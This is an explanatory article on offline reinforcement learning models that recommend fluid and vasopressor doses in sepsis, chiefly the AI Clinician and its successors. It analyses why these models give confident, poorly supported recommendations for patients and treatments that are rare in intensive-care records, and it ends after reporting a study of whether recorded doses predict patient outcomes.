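# Offline reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment and its recommendations for rare patients

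## Sepsis care as a problem for reinforcement learning

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that results from the body's response to infection. It causes about 13 million deaths a year, from about 49 million cases, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the main international treatment guideline (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). Since 2017, several research groups have trained programs on intensive-care records to recommend how much intravenous fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication a patient with sepsis should get over the next few hours. The best known is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. All these programs use offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to treat patients from a fixed set of past records, without trying treatments on patients itself. This is a problem for patients and treatments with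 few examples in the records.

### How much fluid, how much vasopressor

In severe sepsis, blood pressure drops and the organs get too little blood. Clinicians treat this mainly with intravenous fluid, which increases blood volume, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They track organ damage with the SOFA score, which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, with a higher total for sicker patients (*Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria*). An infection that raises the total by two or more points counts as sepsis, and about one in ten patients with such a rise dies, according to *The SOFA score* (2019).

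Fluids and vasopressors can each do harm if the patient gets too little or too much. Too little fluid leaves the organs short of blood, while too much overloads the patient, which is most dangerous where breathing support is scarce. Vasopressors restore blood pressure quickly and reduce the amount of fluid the patient needs, but in a trial that Prescott and colleagues review, using them to aim for a higher blood pressure led to more atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disturbance, and did not reduce deaths.

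The international guideline panel suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kg. That figure rests on observational studies, as no prospective trial has compared different starting volumes. In one observational study of 612 American hospitals, patients who received a moderate volume (typically 4.0 litres) died less often than those who received very little (1.6 litres) or a great deal (6.1 litres). This fits the idea that both extremes harm patients, though doctors had chosen the volumes based on each patient's condition. The European intensive-care society interprets the evidence differently and suggests *up to* 30 millilitres per kilogram rather than at least that much.

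After that first dose the guidance gets looser still. The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM)'s *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) accepts "either a liberal or a restrictive" fluid strategy for patients who still have too little blood flow, based on low-certainty evidence. The evidence for starting vasopressors after fluid rather than alongside it has very low certainty. Moderate-certainty evidence supports aiming for an average blood pressure of 65 mm Hg.

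Trials have not settled how best to use fluids and vasopressors in septic shock. *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock* (2022) describes a small single-hospital trial which reported that a fixed protocol with large fluid volumes cut mortality by 16 percentage points. The protocol went into international guidelines, but three large trials and a pooled analysis of 3,723 patients later failed to confirm the benefit. The multicentre CLOVERS trial found no difference in 90-day deaths between early and delayed vasopressors. By September 2026, according to *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, two more large trials had finished and the debate had shifted from whether early vasopressors are better for everyone to which patients should get them first.

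Practice varies accordingly. *The Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* (2020) describes 591 patients with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure in 70 emergency departments. The middle half of them had received between 3.0 and 5.7 litres of fluid by 24 hours. Some of this spread must come from differences between the patients, but clinicians also disagree about the same patient. In *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis* (2025), many clinicians considered identical written cases. Most chose fluid at the start, but a substantial number chose none. Hjortrup, Haase and colleagues (2016), in *Associations of Hospital and Patient Characteristics with Fluid Resuscitation Volumes*, suspected that vague recommendations contribute to such differences.

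Doctors' disagreement about doses is useful to researchers who study patient records. If every doctor gave similar patients the same dose, the records could not show whether another dose works better.

### A chain of decisions and one late result

Doctors treating sepsis choose doses repeatedly. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), three of whom also co-authored the AI Clinician paper, stress that each choice affects both the patient's later health and which treatments remain possible. A litre of fluid at noon may remove the need for norepinephrine at four, or it may fill the lungs and rule out another litre.

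The result of treatment also comes late and is hard to trace to particular decisions. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas), a simulated version of sepsis care for testing algorithms, distinguishes instructive feedback, which gives the right answer for each case, from evaluative feedback, which only rates the result. Ordinary supervised learning needs the first kind, but sepsis records contain only the second, namely whether the patient lived. When a patient dies, nobody can usually tell which of the many doses should have been different. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out from final results which earlier choices helped.

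Researchers first have to put the problem in a standard form, the Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- A **state** is the program's summary of the patient's condition at one time step, here usually a block of four hours.
- An **action** is the treatment choice for that step. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor give 25 combinations.
- A **reward** is a number that scores what happened. For the AI Clinician it is +100 if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies, and nothing in between.
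- A **policy** is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The *clinicians' policy* is the pattern of treatment in the records; the *learned policy* is what the program recommends after training.
- The **discount factor**, written γ, shrinks rewards that come later. At 0.99, each further step of delay takes one per cent off.

The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. It holds only if the state includes everything from the past that still matters. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no clinician could choose a vasopressor dose well without knowing about a patient's heart condition and the last 24 hours, and neither could a program.

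In an invented example, a 70 kg woman arrives with a mean blood pressure of 56 and a high lactate, a sign that her tissues lack oxygen. That is her state at step 0, and the team gives 1.5 litres of fluid and no vasopressor. Four hours later, at step 1, her pressure is 60 and she needs more oxygen. The team could give another large dose of fluid, but it chooses norepinephrine with little fluid. At step 2 her pressure is 67 and her lactate is falling, so the team continues the same treatment. To keep the example short, her record ends there. She survives, so her rewards are 0, 0 and +100. The return, which is the discounted sum of these rewards from step 0, is 0.99² × 100, or about 98.

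One patient's return is partly luck. The **value** of a state is the average return from there onwards under a given policy, and an action in a state has a value too: the average return if the team takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the relation that ties the two together, the Bellman equation. In words, the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow:

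$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the immediate reward and *P* the probability of each next state *s′*. *V* is the value of a state, and *Q* is the value of taking an action in that state.

In a simplified version of step 1, only two states can follow. "Improving" has a value of 80, or roughly nine survivors in ten, and "worsening" has a value of 20, or roughly six in ten. If 70 per cent of comparable patients improved on norepinephrine, that action is worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), about 61. If only 40 per cent improved after more fluid, that action is worth about 44. The learned policy therefore picks norepinephrine, and the step-1 state gets a value of 61. The same calculation at step 0 uses that value, so the single reward at the end affects the value of every earlier action, including the first litre of fluid.

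The arithmetic is correct for any inputs, so the accuracy of the result depends on the 70 and 40 per cent figures, which come from counting what happened to past patients.

### Learning without trying

A program that learns a video game fills such gaps by experiment. It occasionally makes a random move and corrects its estimate if the move turns out badly. Q-learning, a standard method that updates action values from one experience at a time, provably finds the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. No hospital could allow this kind of experimentation. In offline learning, the program learns from records of what doctors did, so it sees outcomes only for treatments that patients received. If it misjudges a dose that nobody used, it cannot correct the error by trying that dose on a later patient.

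In a 2017 case described by Riachi and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues trained a program with rewards based partly on the SOFA score, and it recommended *less* aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of severe cases in the data. Gottesman and others later explained it more specifically. Doctors had treated severe sepsis aggressively, and those patients had high SOFA scores, which the reward function penalised, so aggressive treatment was associated with low returns. Records of severely ill patients whom doctors left largely untreated would have corrected the impression that aggressive treatment was to blame, but there were none. This explanation seems better because it also accounts for the direction of the error, whereas scarce data alone could have pushed the recommendation either way.

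### The databases

Most of the work draws on three public collections. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) released one of them in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. It covers 38,597 adults with 53,423 intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The records include vital signs about every hour, infusions, notes and deaths, with an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results per admission. Choudhary and colleagues extracted about 17,000 patients with sepsis from the database. The hospital used two bedside computer systems over those years, and they recorded fluid intake so differently that the database keeps the two sets in separate tables, which matters for dosing.

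MIMIC-IV covers the same hospital as MIMIC-III, from 2008 to 2019. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports 73,181 intensive-care stays, and *M3* (2026) reports 94,458 for a later release. Because the two databases share a hospital and some years, a policy's good results on both do not show that it would work elsewhere. MIMIC-IV also lacks some information that doctors had at the time. For example, laboratories report interim results of bacterial cultures to the ward, but MIMIC-IV keeps only the final result. For deaths outside hospital, its developers replaced the federal file used in MIMIC-III with Massachusetts state records because they doubted the file's quality. MIMIC-IV includes these deaths for up to one year after a patient's last discharge.

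Only the eICU database covers hospitals outside Boston. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes 200,859 stays of 139,367 patients in 2014 and 2015 at 208 American hospitals, not including the Boston hospital. The records are incomplete. Only 152 of the 208 hospitals have data on drug infusions, including vasopressors, and free-text notes were removed for privacy. More than half of the hospitals have no entries on end-of-life plans, and the others have them for fewer than one stay in five. So when a patient got little treatment and died, a researcher often cannot tell whether the dose was too low or the family and doctors had agreed to stop treatment. Pollard and colleagues also warn that hospitals collected these data for care, and that inconsistencies too small to matter at the bedside can distort an analysis.

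### Support, and two ways to lack it

Even a dataset of 17,000 patients can contain few examples of many treatment choices. Choudhary and colleagues, who largely follow the AI Clinician's design, sort the patients into 716 states with 25 possible actions, which makes 17,900 combinations of state and action. The average patient history in their data has about 13 steps, so there are about 226,000 patient-steps, or an average of fewer than 13 per combination. These are spread unevenly, because doctors use a few doses for much of the treatment in any given state and hardly ever use many of the others.

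**Support** refers to the states and actions for which the records hold enough examples to learn from. Researchers have to judge how many is enough. The AI Clinician's threshold was 5 occurrences of an action in a state, and Choudhary and colleagues raised it to 20 to get more accurate probabilities. With five examples, one different outcome changes an estimated probability by 20 percentage points. The five examples may also come from fewer than five patients, because the same patient can enter a state more than once.

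In the ICU-Sepsis simulation, an action with fewer examples than the threshold leads to the average result of the well-recorded actions in that state. Under this rule, a policy that picks doses at random saves 78 per cent of simulated patients, the same share as the clinicians' policy. This result does not show that dosing is unimportant. Choudhary and colleagues note that the simulation can represent only reasonable treatments, because trained physicians made few poor decisions and the threshold removed the rarest ones. They warn against using the simulation to guide medical practice.

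A recommendation can lack support because it gives a common type of patient a rare treatment. For example, a database may hold hundreds of patients similar to a 70-year-old man with pneumonia and moderately low blood pressure. Nearly all of them got some fluid and little norepinephrine, while perhaps four got a high dose of norepinephrine and no fluid. Those four cases provide almost no evidence about how well that treatment works, but a simple count shows how few there are, and well-documented doses are available as alternatives.

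The harder case is a patient who is rare altogether, such as a woman of 28 with sepsis, a failing liver and an inherited blood disorder. No dose has a track record in people like her that the program could fall back on. Counting how often each dose was given in a state may not reveal the problem, because the usual clustering method assigns every patient to the nearest state on a few dozen measurements, however far away that state is. Choudhary and colleagues remove states in which no action reaches the threshold, but this catches rare patients only if they form a state of their own. If the woman is assigned to a state with hundreds of ordinary patients, the count will be high and the program will recommend the dose that suited them.

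## How the AI Clinician turns patient records into doses

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built the AI Clinician from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III. Its clustering step could place the 28-year-old woman among ordinary patients. The finished program is essentially a lookup table, and the hard part is filling it in. To choose a treatment, the program works out which of 750 states a patient is in and reads off one fluid dose and one vasopressor dose.

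### From charts to states and doses

Komorowski and colleagues studied adults with sepsis but excluded those whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. Such patients are often on high doses of vasopressors, which their doctors stop once they consider further treatment futile. The doses are then no longer meant to keep the patient alive, so they would mislead a program that learned from them. The researchers inferred withdrawal when a patient had received vasopressors, was off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours.

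For the remaining patients, the researchers extracted 48 variables, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment so far. The data run from up to a day before the estimated onset of sepsis to two days after it, in four-hour steps, so each patient has at most 18 steps. When a step contained several measurements of a variable, they averaged them (heart rate, for example) or added them up (urine output). Averaging loses some detail, so a patient whose blood pressure collapsed for twenty minutes and recovered can end up with the same number as one whose pressure was slightly low for the full four hours.

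K-means clustering then groups similar patient-steps into states. Each patient-step becomes a point with one coordinate per variable, rescaled so that no variable dominates because of its units. The algorithm places 750 centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. More states would make the patients within each one more similar, but the researchers found that using more than 1,000 produced states with very few patients. They added two final states, death and discharge.

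The actions come from the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour step. Level 1 means none of the drug, and the other four levels are quarters of all the non-zero doses:

| Level | Fluid in four hours (ml) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

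The AI Clinician divides doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors into five levels each, giving 25 possible actions, and recommends the median dose of the level it selects. The top fluid level has no upper limit, so 600 ml and three litres count as the same action. This is a serious limitation in the first hours of treatment, when the guideline suggests about two litres for a 70 kg patient and doctors mostly choose between amounts in the top level.

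### From states to a policy

The AI Clinician estimates the probability of each move between states by counting how often that move followed each action in the records. A threshold of five occurrences limits the program to treatments that doctors used with some regularity.

The reward of +100 or −100 depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days, and the discount factor of 0.99 gives late deaths nearly as much weight as early ones. For the value of a state under a policy π, the Bellman equation takes this form, with the reward attached to the state the patient moves into:

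$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

The learned policy picks the action with the highest value in each state:

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

These two formulas depend on each other, since the best action now depends on the value of later states, and that value depends on what the policy does there. Policy iteration solves them by alternating between them. It starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every state under it, and switches each state to its best action given those values. It then repeats both steps with the new policy.

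An invented example shows why the algorithm needs more than one round. Suppose that for patients in shock, norepinephrine leads to survival 60 per cent of the time and death 40 per cent, while fluid leads to a "stabilising" state 80 per cent of the time and death 20 per cent. The random starting policy picks a poor dose for stabilising patients and half of them die, so that state has a value of 0. In shock, fluid is therefore worth −20 and norepinephrine +20, and the algorithm recommends norepinephrine. In the same round, it also finds a dose that 90 per cent of stabilising patients survive, which raises the value of that state to 80. In the next round, fluid is worth 0.8 × 0.99 × 80 − 20, or about 43, so the recommendation for shock changes to fluid. A further round changes nothing, and the algorithm stops.

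The flip also shows that a recommendation is based on an assumption about later treatment. In this example, fluid is the better choice only if the team gives the better dose at the next step. If a doctor accepts the program's advice at noon and overrules it at four, the patient gets a combination whose value the program never estimated.

Komorowski and colleagues needed values for the clinicians' policy too. They got these by running through the recorded histories and adjusting the value of each action a little at a time towards what followed it:

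$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here *a′* is the treatment the doctors actually gave next, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The values had levelled off after 500,000 histories, drawn repeatedly from the same patients. Low-valued actions were associated with high mortality, a basic check that the values relate to patient outcomes.

### Choosing one model out of 500

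A different sample of patients, or a different starting point for the clustering, produces different states and therefore a different policy. The researchers therefore built 500 models, each from a random 80 per cent of the admissions, and scored each one on the remaining 20 per cent. The score was an estimate of the policy's value that gave more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembled the policy's recommendations. They recalculated it on many random resamples of the patients to get a range for each model, then kept the model whose range had the highest lower end (the 95 per cent confidence lower bound).

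This is more careful than picking the highest average, but the best of 500 noisy scores is probably partly due to luck, and testing on the same patients can't show how much. The estimate for the clinicians is also uncertain. The researchers kept the learned policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' policy from 500 different clusterings. The lower bound for the learned policy was above the upper bound for the clinicians 66.4 per cent of the time. They then tested the chosen model on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units.

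### The published results

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the median value of the learned policy in those other units at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 to +100. They concluded that the value of the AI Clinician's choices was on average "reliably higher" than that of human clinicians' choices.

These values correspond to death rates. A patient who survives after all 18 steps has a return of 0.99¹⁷ × 100, or 84.3, and one with a shorter history has slightly more. A value of 84.5 therefore means that almost everyone survives. In fact, 16.4 per cent of these patients died in hospital, which gives a value of about 57, matching the researchers' estimate for the clinicians. Taken literally, the result implies that better dosing of two treatments would prevent nearly all hospital deaths from sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues did not claim this. They wrote that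 even a small percentage reduction in deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year, and called for clinical trials. But the literal reading is a good reason to examine closely how they made the estimate.

The program differed from the doctors mainly by recommending less fluid and more vasopressor on average. Patients received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, but would have received them 30 per cent of the time under the program's recommendations. When the vasopressor doses differed, the doctors had given less than the program recommended in 75 per cent of cases. Among patients who got too little by the program's standard, the median shortfall was 0.13 µg per kg per minute, which is substantial given that the second level in the table ends at 0.08. The researchers cited earlier suggestions that starting low-dose vasopressors early spares patients excess fluid as support for their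 result.

Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations, and it rose as doses went further above or below them. This is weaker evidence for the recommendations than it seems. Fluid doses matched only 36 per cent of the time and vasopressor doses 58 per cent. Patients were on vasopressors only 17 per cent of the time, so at least 41 of those 58 percentage points must be cases in which the program recommended none and the doctors gave none. Patients who need no vasopressor are generally less sick and would tend to survive whatever the program recommended.

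### Replacing the table with a neural network

Other groups kept most of this design and changed one part at a time. An early change was to remove the clusters, because all patients in a cluster get the same dose. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) did this in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, starting from an earlier clustered model by Komorowski's group. Their program, trained on 17,898 MIMIC-III patients, takes 47 measurements directly. A neural network turns these into 25 values, one for each of the same 25 actions, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. The final reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death in hospital.

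Training a network of this kind, called a deep Q-network, means comparing its value for the recorded action with a target:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Taking the maximum in this formula tends to overestimate values, because each of the 25 estimates contains some error and the highest is likely to be one whose error is upward. The target then passes this excess back to earlier steps. Raghu and colleagues reduced the problem with a "double" network, in which one network selects the best next action and a second, slower-changing copy supplies its value, so that a chance error in one isn't automatically repeated in the other. They also penalised values beyond ±15, since no patient can receive more than the final reward. A "duelling" structure splits each value into how well the patient is doing and how much the dose adds, because a patient about to leave intensive care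 has good prospects under almost any dose.

Neither the double network nor the penalty accounts for how many patients received a dose. In the AI Clinician's table, an action that no patient received has a count of zero and is excluded. The network has no counts and produces 25 values for any patient. It extrapolates from other doses and other patients to value doses that nobody gave to similar patients.

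Raghu and colleagues estimated hospital mortality at 13.9 per cent under the clinicians' policy, 12.8 per cent under the basic network, and 11.2 per cent under a version that first compressed the measurements with a second network, an autoencoder. They announced a possible reduction of up to 3.6 percentage points, although the central estimates differ by only 2.7. The larger figure matches the widest gap the error margins allow, from the top of the clinicians' range to the bottom of the autoencoder version's. In the dose-matching check for fluids, observed mortality fell as the dose patients received moved away from the autoencoder version's recommendation, so the policy with the lowest estimated mortality looked worse than the basic network on this test.

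The same group then supplemented the final reward. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added a reward at every step, based on changes in the SOFA score and in lactate:

$$r = -0.025\,[\text{SOFA unchanged and above 0}] - 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} - 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so the lactate term can never exceed 2 in size, but within that limit it dominates the reward. A rise of 1 in lactate lowers the reward by about 1.5, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, a catastrophic deterioration on a scale that ends at 24. The program with this reward treated the sickest patients less aggressively than doctors did. For patients with SOFA scores above 15, mortality was not lowest when doctors' doses matched the program's, and Raghu and colleagues advised against relying on it for these patients.

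In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and Singh trained a network to predict how a patient's measurements would change over four hours. They then started with a copy of the clinicians' policy and improved it on patients simulated by the network. The simulator was less accurate for patients with low or high SOFA scores, so they used the learned policy only for patients in the middle range and the clinicians' policy for everyone else. This combination had estimated values of 12.1 and 12.8 by two methods, compared with 10.2 and 9.87 for the clinicians' policy alone. A third method gave values between 9.33 and 9.36 for all the combinations, so whether the policy improved on the clinicians' depends on which estimate is right.

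It isn't clear that giving up the clusters helped. In *Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu later compared several ways of representing patients under the same reward and evaluation. Tabular Q-learning and deep Q-learning performed best.

### Designs since 2024

In 2024 Choi, Oh and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, returned to the deep Q-network with 47 variables and no clusters. They trained it on 16,744 MIMIC-III admissions, with a reward of +1 or −1 for survival at 90 days. They argued that values in the middle of a patient's treatment are unreliable, and that training should rely more on the final outcome. To achieve this they introduced a "highlight coefficient", *h*, which they set to 100. Training tries to make the two sides of this equation equal:

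$$\frac{Q(s,a)}{h} = r + \frac{\gamma}{h}\,Q_{\text{target}}$$

Multiplying both sides by *h* gives Q = *h*r + γQ_target, the ordinary deep Q-network equation with a final reward of ±100, which the AI Clinician also uses. The coefficient may well make training steadier, as Choi and colleagues report, but it doesn't change which policy solves the equation.

The second addition stops training and raises *h* whenever the values go beyond what the final reward allows. This catches impossible values, but it can't catch a rare dose whose value is greatly overestimated and still within the permitted range, which is the more worrying error for a patient with few precedents.

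Like Komorowski's group, Choi and colleagues trained 500 models and kept the best, but they scored them more simply, by the survival rate among patients who had received the dose the model recommended. On held-out MIMIC-III patients, the best model scored 86.48 per cent, compared with 76.45 per cent for patients overall, giving their headline gain of 10.03 percentage points. The median model gained 7.9 points. In the eICU database, the headline gain of 9.81 points is also the highest of 2,000 resampled tests, and the average gain was 7.0. All these figures compare different groups of patients, and those whose doses matched the model's recommendations may simply have been healthier.

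The policy learned by Choi and colleagues' model recommends a vasopressor in about 40 per cent of treatment steps, whereas doctors gave one in about 16 per cent. The AI Clinician also recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them, but by a smaller margin. Where doctors chose medium doses, Choi and colleagues' policy tends to recommend either low or high ones. It also raises the vasopressor dose with age and with blood urea nitrogen, a marker of poor kidney function, while the doctors' doses barely changed with either. The researchers suggest that the policy may reflect immune suppression caused by moderate, prolonged doses, and they cite animal research. The records aren't enough to confirm this, and an error in the learned values would be a simpler explanation. The researchers say the model is not ready for clinical use.

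More recent designs have tried to improve how the program represents a patient's past. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers, 2025) represents each patient as a graph, in which every four-hour step is a node and the treatment given is a link to the next. A neural network condenses the graph up to the present into 64 numbers, which serve as the state. Two patients with identical current measurements can then be in different states if one has already had four litres of fluid and the other has had none. To choose doses, the paper uses batch-constrained Q-learning, a form of conservative training that keeps the policy close to actions in the records.

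The 25 actions have outlasted most other parts of the original design, but not every later study keeps them. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) follows the AI Clinician's data preparation but replaces the grid with continuous doses, so 600 ml and three litres no longer count as the same treatment. Continuous doses also make exact repetitions much rarer, so counting examples requires a rule for which doses are close enough to be grouped together.

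*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) keeps the grid of 25 actions but splits the decision into two steps. A language model trained to imitate clinicians assigns each action a probability and proposes the likely ones. A separate program, the critic, then picks the proposal with the highest estimated long-term value. The language model writes its explanation only after this choice, so the explanation cannot influence the dose. However, a doctor reading a fluent explanation may not learn why that dose scored highest.

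## Why patients rare in the data get confident, unusual doses

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a standard algorithm on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Its policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which makes little clinical sense. As with the program that Raghu and colleagues trained in 2017, this happened because doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, many had died anyway, and almost none had gone untreated.

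The 2017 reward also penalised rising SOFA scores, but the 2018 experiment used only a final reward that depended on whether the patient survived, so the deaths alone were enough to produce the error.

Besides thin data, a limited choice of treatments can cause odd recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues also trained a program that could decide only when to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it recommended this noticeably more often than doctors did. The program had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared.

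### Two hundred patients against five

A hypothetical example shows how a few patients can outweigh hundreds. In one patient state, doctors gave treatment A 200 times and treatment B five times. Survival earns a reward of +100 and death −100, with no discounting.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Times given | 200 | 5 |
| Deaths | 80 | 1 |
| Estimated mortality | 40% | 20% |
| Exact 95% interval for mortality | 33% to 47% | 0.5% to 72% |
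| Estimated value | 20 | 60 |
| Value at the worst end of the interval | 6 | −43 |

The program compares 20 with 60 and picks B, but five patients are too few to estimate B's value reliably. If B's true mortality were 40 per cent, the same as A's, a group of five patients would still have one death or none about a third of the time. One more death would have cut B's estimated value to 20, equal to A's. The AI Clinician's minimum of five occurrences would not have excluded B.

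A program that compared the worst plausible values would choose A, because 6 is higher than −43. But B may really be the better treatment, and the program would then miss it. Conservative training, which lowers the estimated values of poorly supported actions, involves the same tradeoff.

The interval for B is also too narrow, because it accounts only for chance variation and assumes that the five patients were like the other 200. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that the sickest patients get different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture. If doctors reserved B for patients who looked stronger at the bedside, even a thousand such cases could bias the program's estimate of B.

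### The highest of 25 estimates

The problem gets worse with 25 actions to compare. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients in some state die whatever dose they get, so every action has a true value of 20. Five of the actions have 200 patients each, and the other twenty have five each.

The estimates for the five common actions will mostly fall between 6 and 34. There is an 80 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty rare actions has no deaths, which gives it a value of 100, and at least one almost certainly has no more than one death. So the program nearly always recommends a rare action, and the value it assigns to that action averages about 92.

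This happens even though each estimate is right on average. If $\hat{Q}$ is the estimated value and $Q$ the true one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a Q(s,a)$$

The gap grows with the noise in the estimates. At a mortality of 40 per cent, the standard error of a value is about 7 points with 200 patients and 44 points with five. The rarest actions therefore have the most extreme estimates, including the highest. Gottesman and colleagues warn that algorithms can underestimate the value of rare actions as well as overestimate it. But if the few patients given a rare dose happened to do badly, the program doesn't choose that dose, so the errors that affect patients are mostly overestimates.

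The excess also spreads to earlier decisions. If the program values this state at 92 when it is worth 20, it overestimates the value of an earlier action that leads there half the time by about 36 points. The double network that Raghu and colleagues used helps with errors that differ between the two networks, but both networks learn from the same records, so five lucky patients skew the estimates of both.

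Such a program reduces 25 estimates to one dose. The doctor sees only that dose, so one based on 200 patients looks the same as one based on five. The recommendation is confident in the sense that it comes without any sign of how uncertain it is.

Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the procedure four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26 per cent of recommendations. When they used 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14 per cent. The models were deliberately simple, but a doctor who saw only one of them would not have known that a rerun would probably give a different recommendation.

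Neural networks have the same weakness. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) trained a duelling double network several times on 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, changing only the random starting weights. The policies had similar estimated values but differed considerably in how they used vasopressors, so the estimated values gave no good reason to prefer one policy to another.

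### A state for every patient

So far the examples have assumed that the program puts patients in the right state. A clustered program places each new patient by distance:

$$\text{state}(x) = \arg\min_k \,\lVert x - c_k \rVert^2$$

Here *x* is the patient's list of measurements and $c_k$ is the centre of state *k*. The rule assigns every patient to a state, no matter how far the patient is from its centre. The AI Clinician used it to place patients from other hospitals, and Raghu and colleagues used it in their baseline, a clustered model with 1,250 states.

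The 28-year-old woman with a failing liver shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose a typical member of her nearest state differs from its centre by 0.6 standard deviations on each of 48 variables. That patient's distance from the centre is √(48 × 0.36), or about 4.2. The woman also differs by 0.6 on 47 of the variables, but her bilirubin, which rises when the liver fails, is five standard deviations away. Her distance is √(47 × 0.36 + 25), or about 6.5. This is only about one and a half times the typical patient's distance, although her liver failure might matter more for her treatment than all the other variables together. Her inherited blood disorder could enter the calculation only through a general index of other illnesses, which the AI Clinician's public code leaves out.

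Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, found a real case of this kind. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code on 20,090 MIMIC-III admissions and used the model to simulate what would happen to patients under the learned policy. Then they picked out patients whose simulated outcomes were far better than their actual ones and read their medical notes. One had pneumonia behind a blocked airway. A scan showed that the blockage was a large lung tumour, and the patient died of respiratory failure. The simulated patient survived in all five runs and left intensive care at the first step in two of them. Ji and colleagues selected extreme cases, so this one can't show how common such errors are. It does show that the model can predict an ordinary recovery when the most important fact about a patient isn't among its variables.

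Replacing the clusters with a neural network doesn't remove the problem, and the network's extrapolation is harder to inspect than a distance.

### Whether the recorded doses predict anything

All of this matters less if different doses have large effects, because large effects can be detected even in small samples. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, examined whether the records contain a usable signal about doses. Using data from 33,779 patients in MIMIC-IV and eICU, with about two million hourly steps, they trained neural networks to predict how sick each patient would be 6, 12 and 18 hours later, as measured by SOFA and two other common scores.

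One group of networks received the patient's condition and the doses doctors gave over the following hours. The researchers replaced every dose with the average dose for a second group, which removed the information about what each patient was given. A third group received the doses but not the patient's condition. The researchers trained 81 networks in total, counting every combination of score, time span and random start.

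Networks trained with the real doses predicted about as well as those trained without them. The researchers also gave the trained networks false doses, either setting them all to zero or shuffling the real doses at random. Prediction errors with true, zero and shuffled doses stayed within 0.1 standard deviations of each other for SOFA, and within 0.05 for the other scores.

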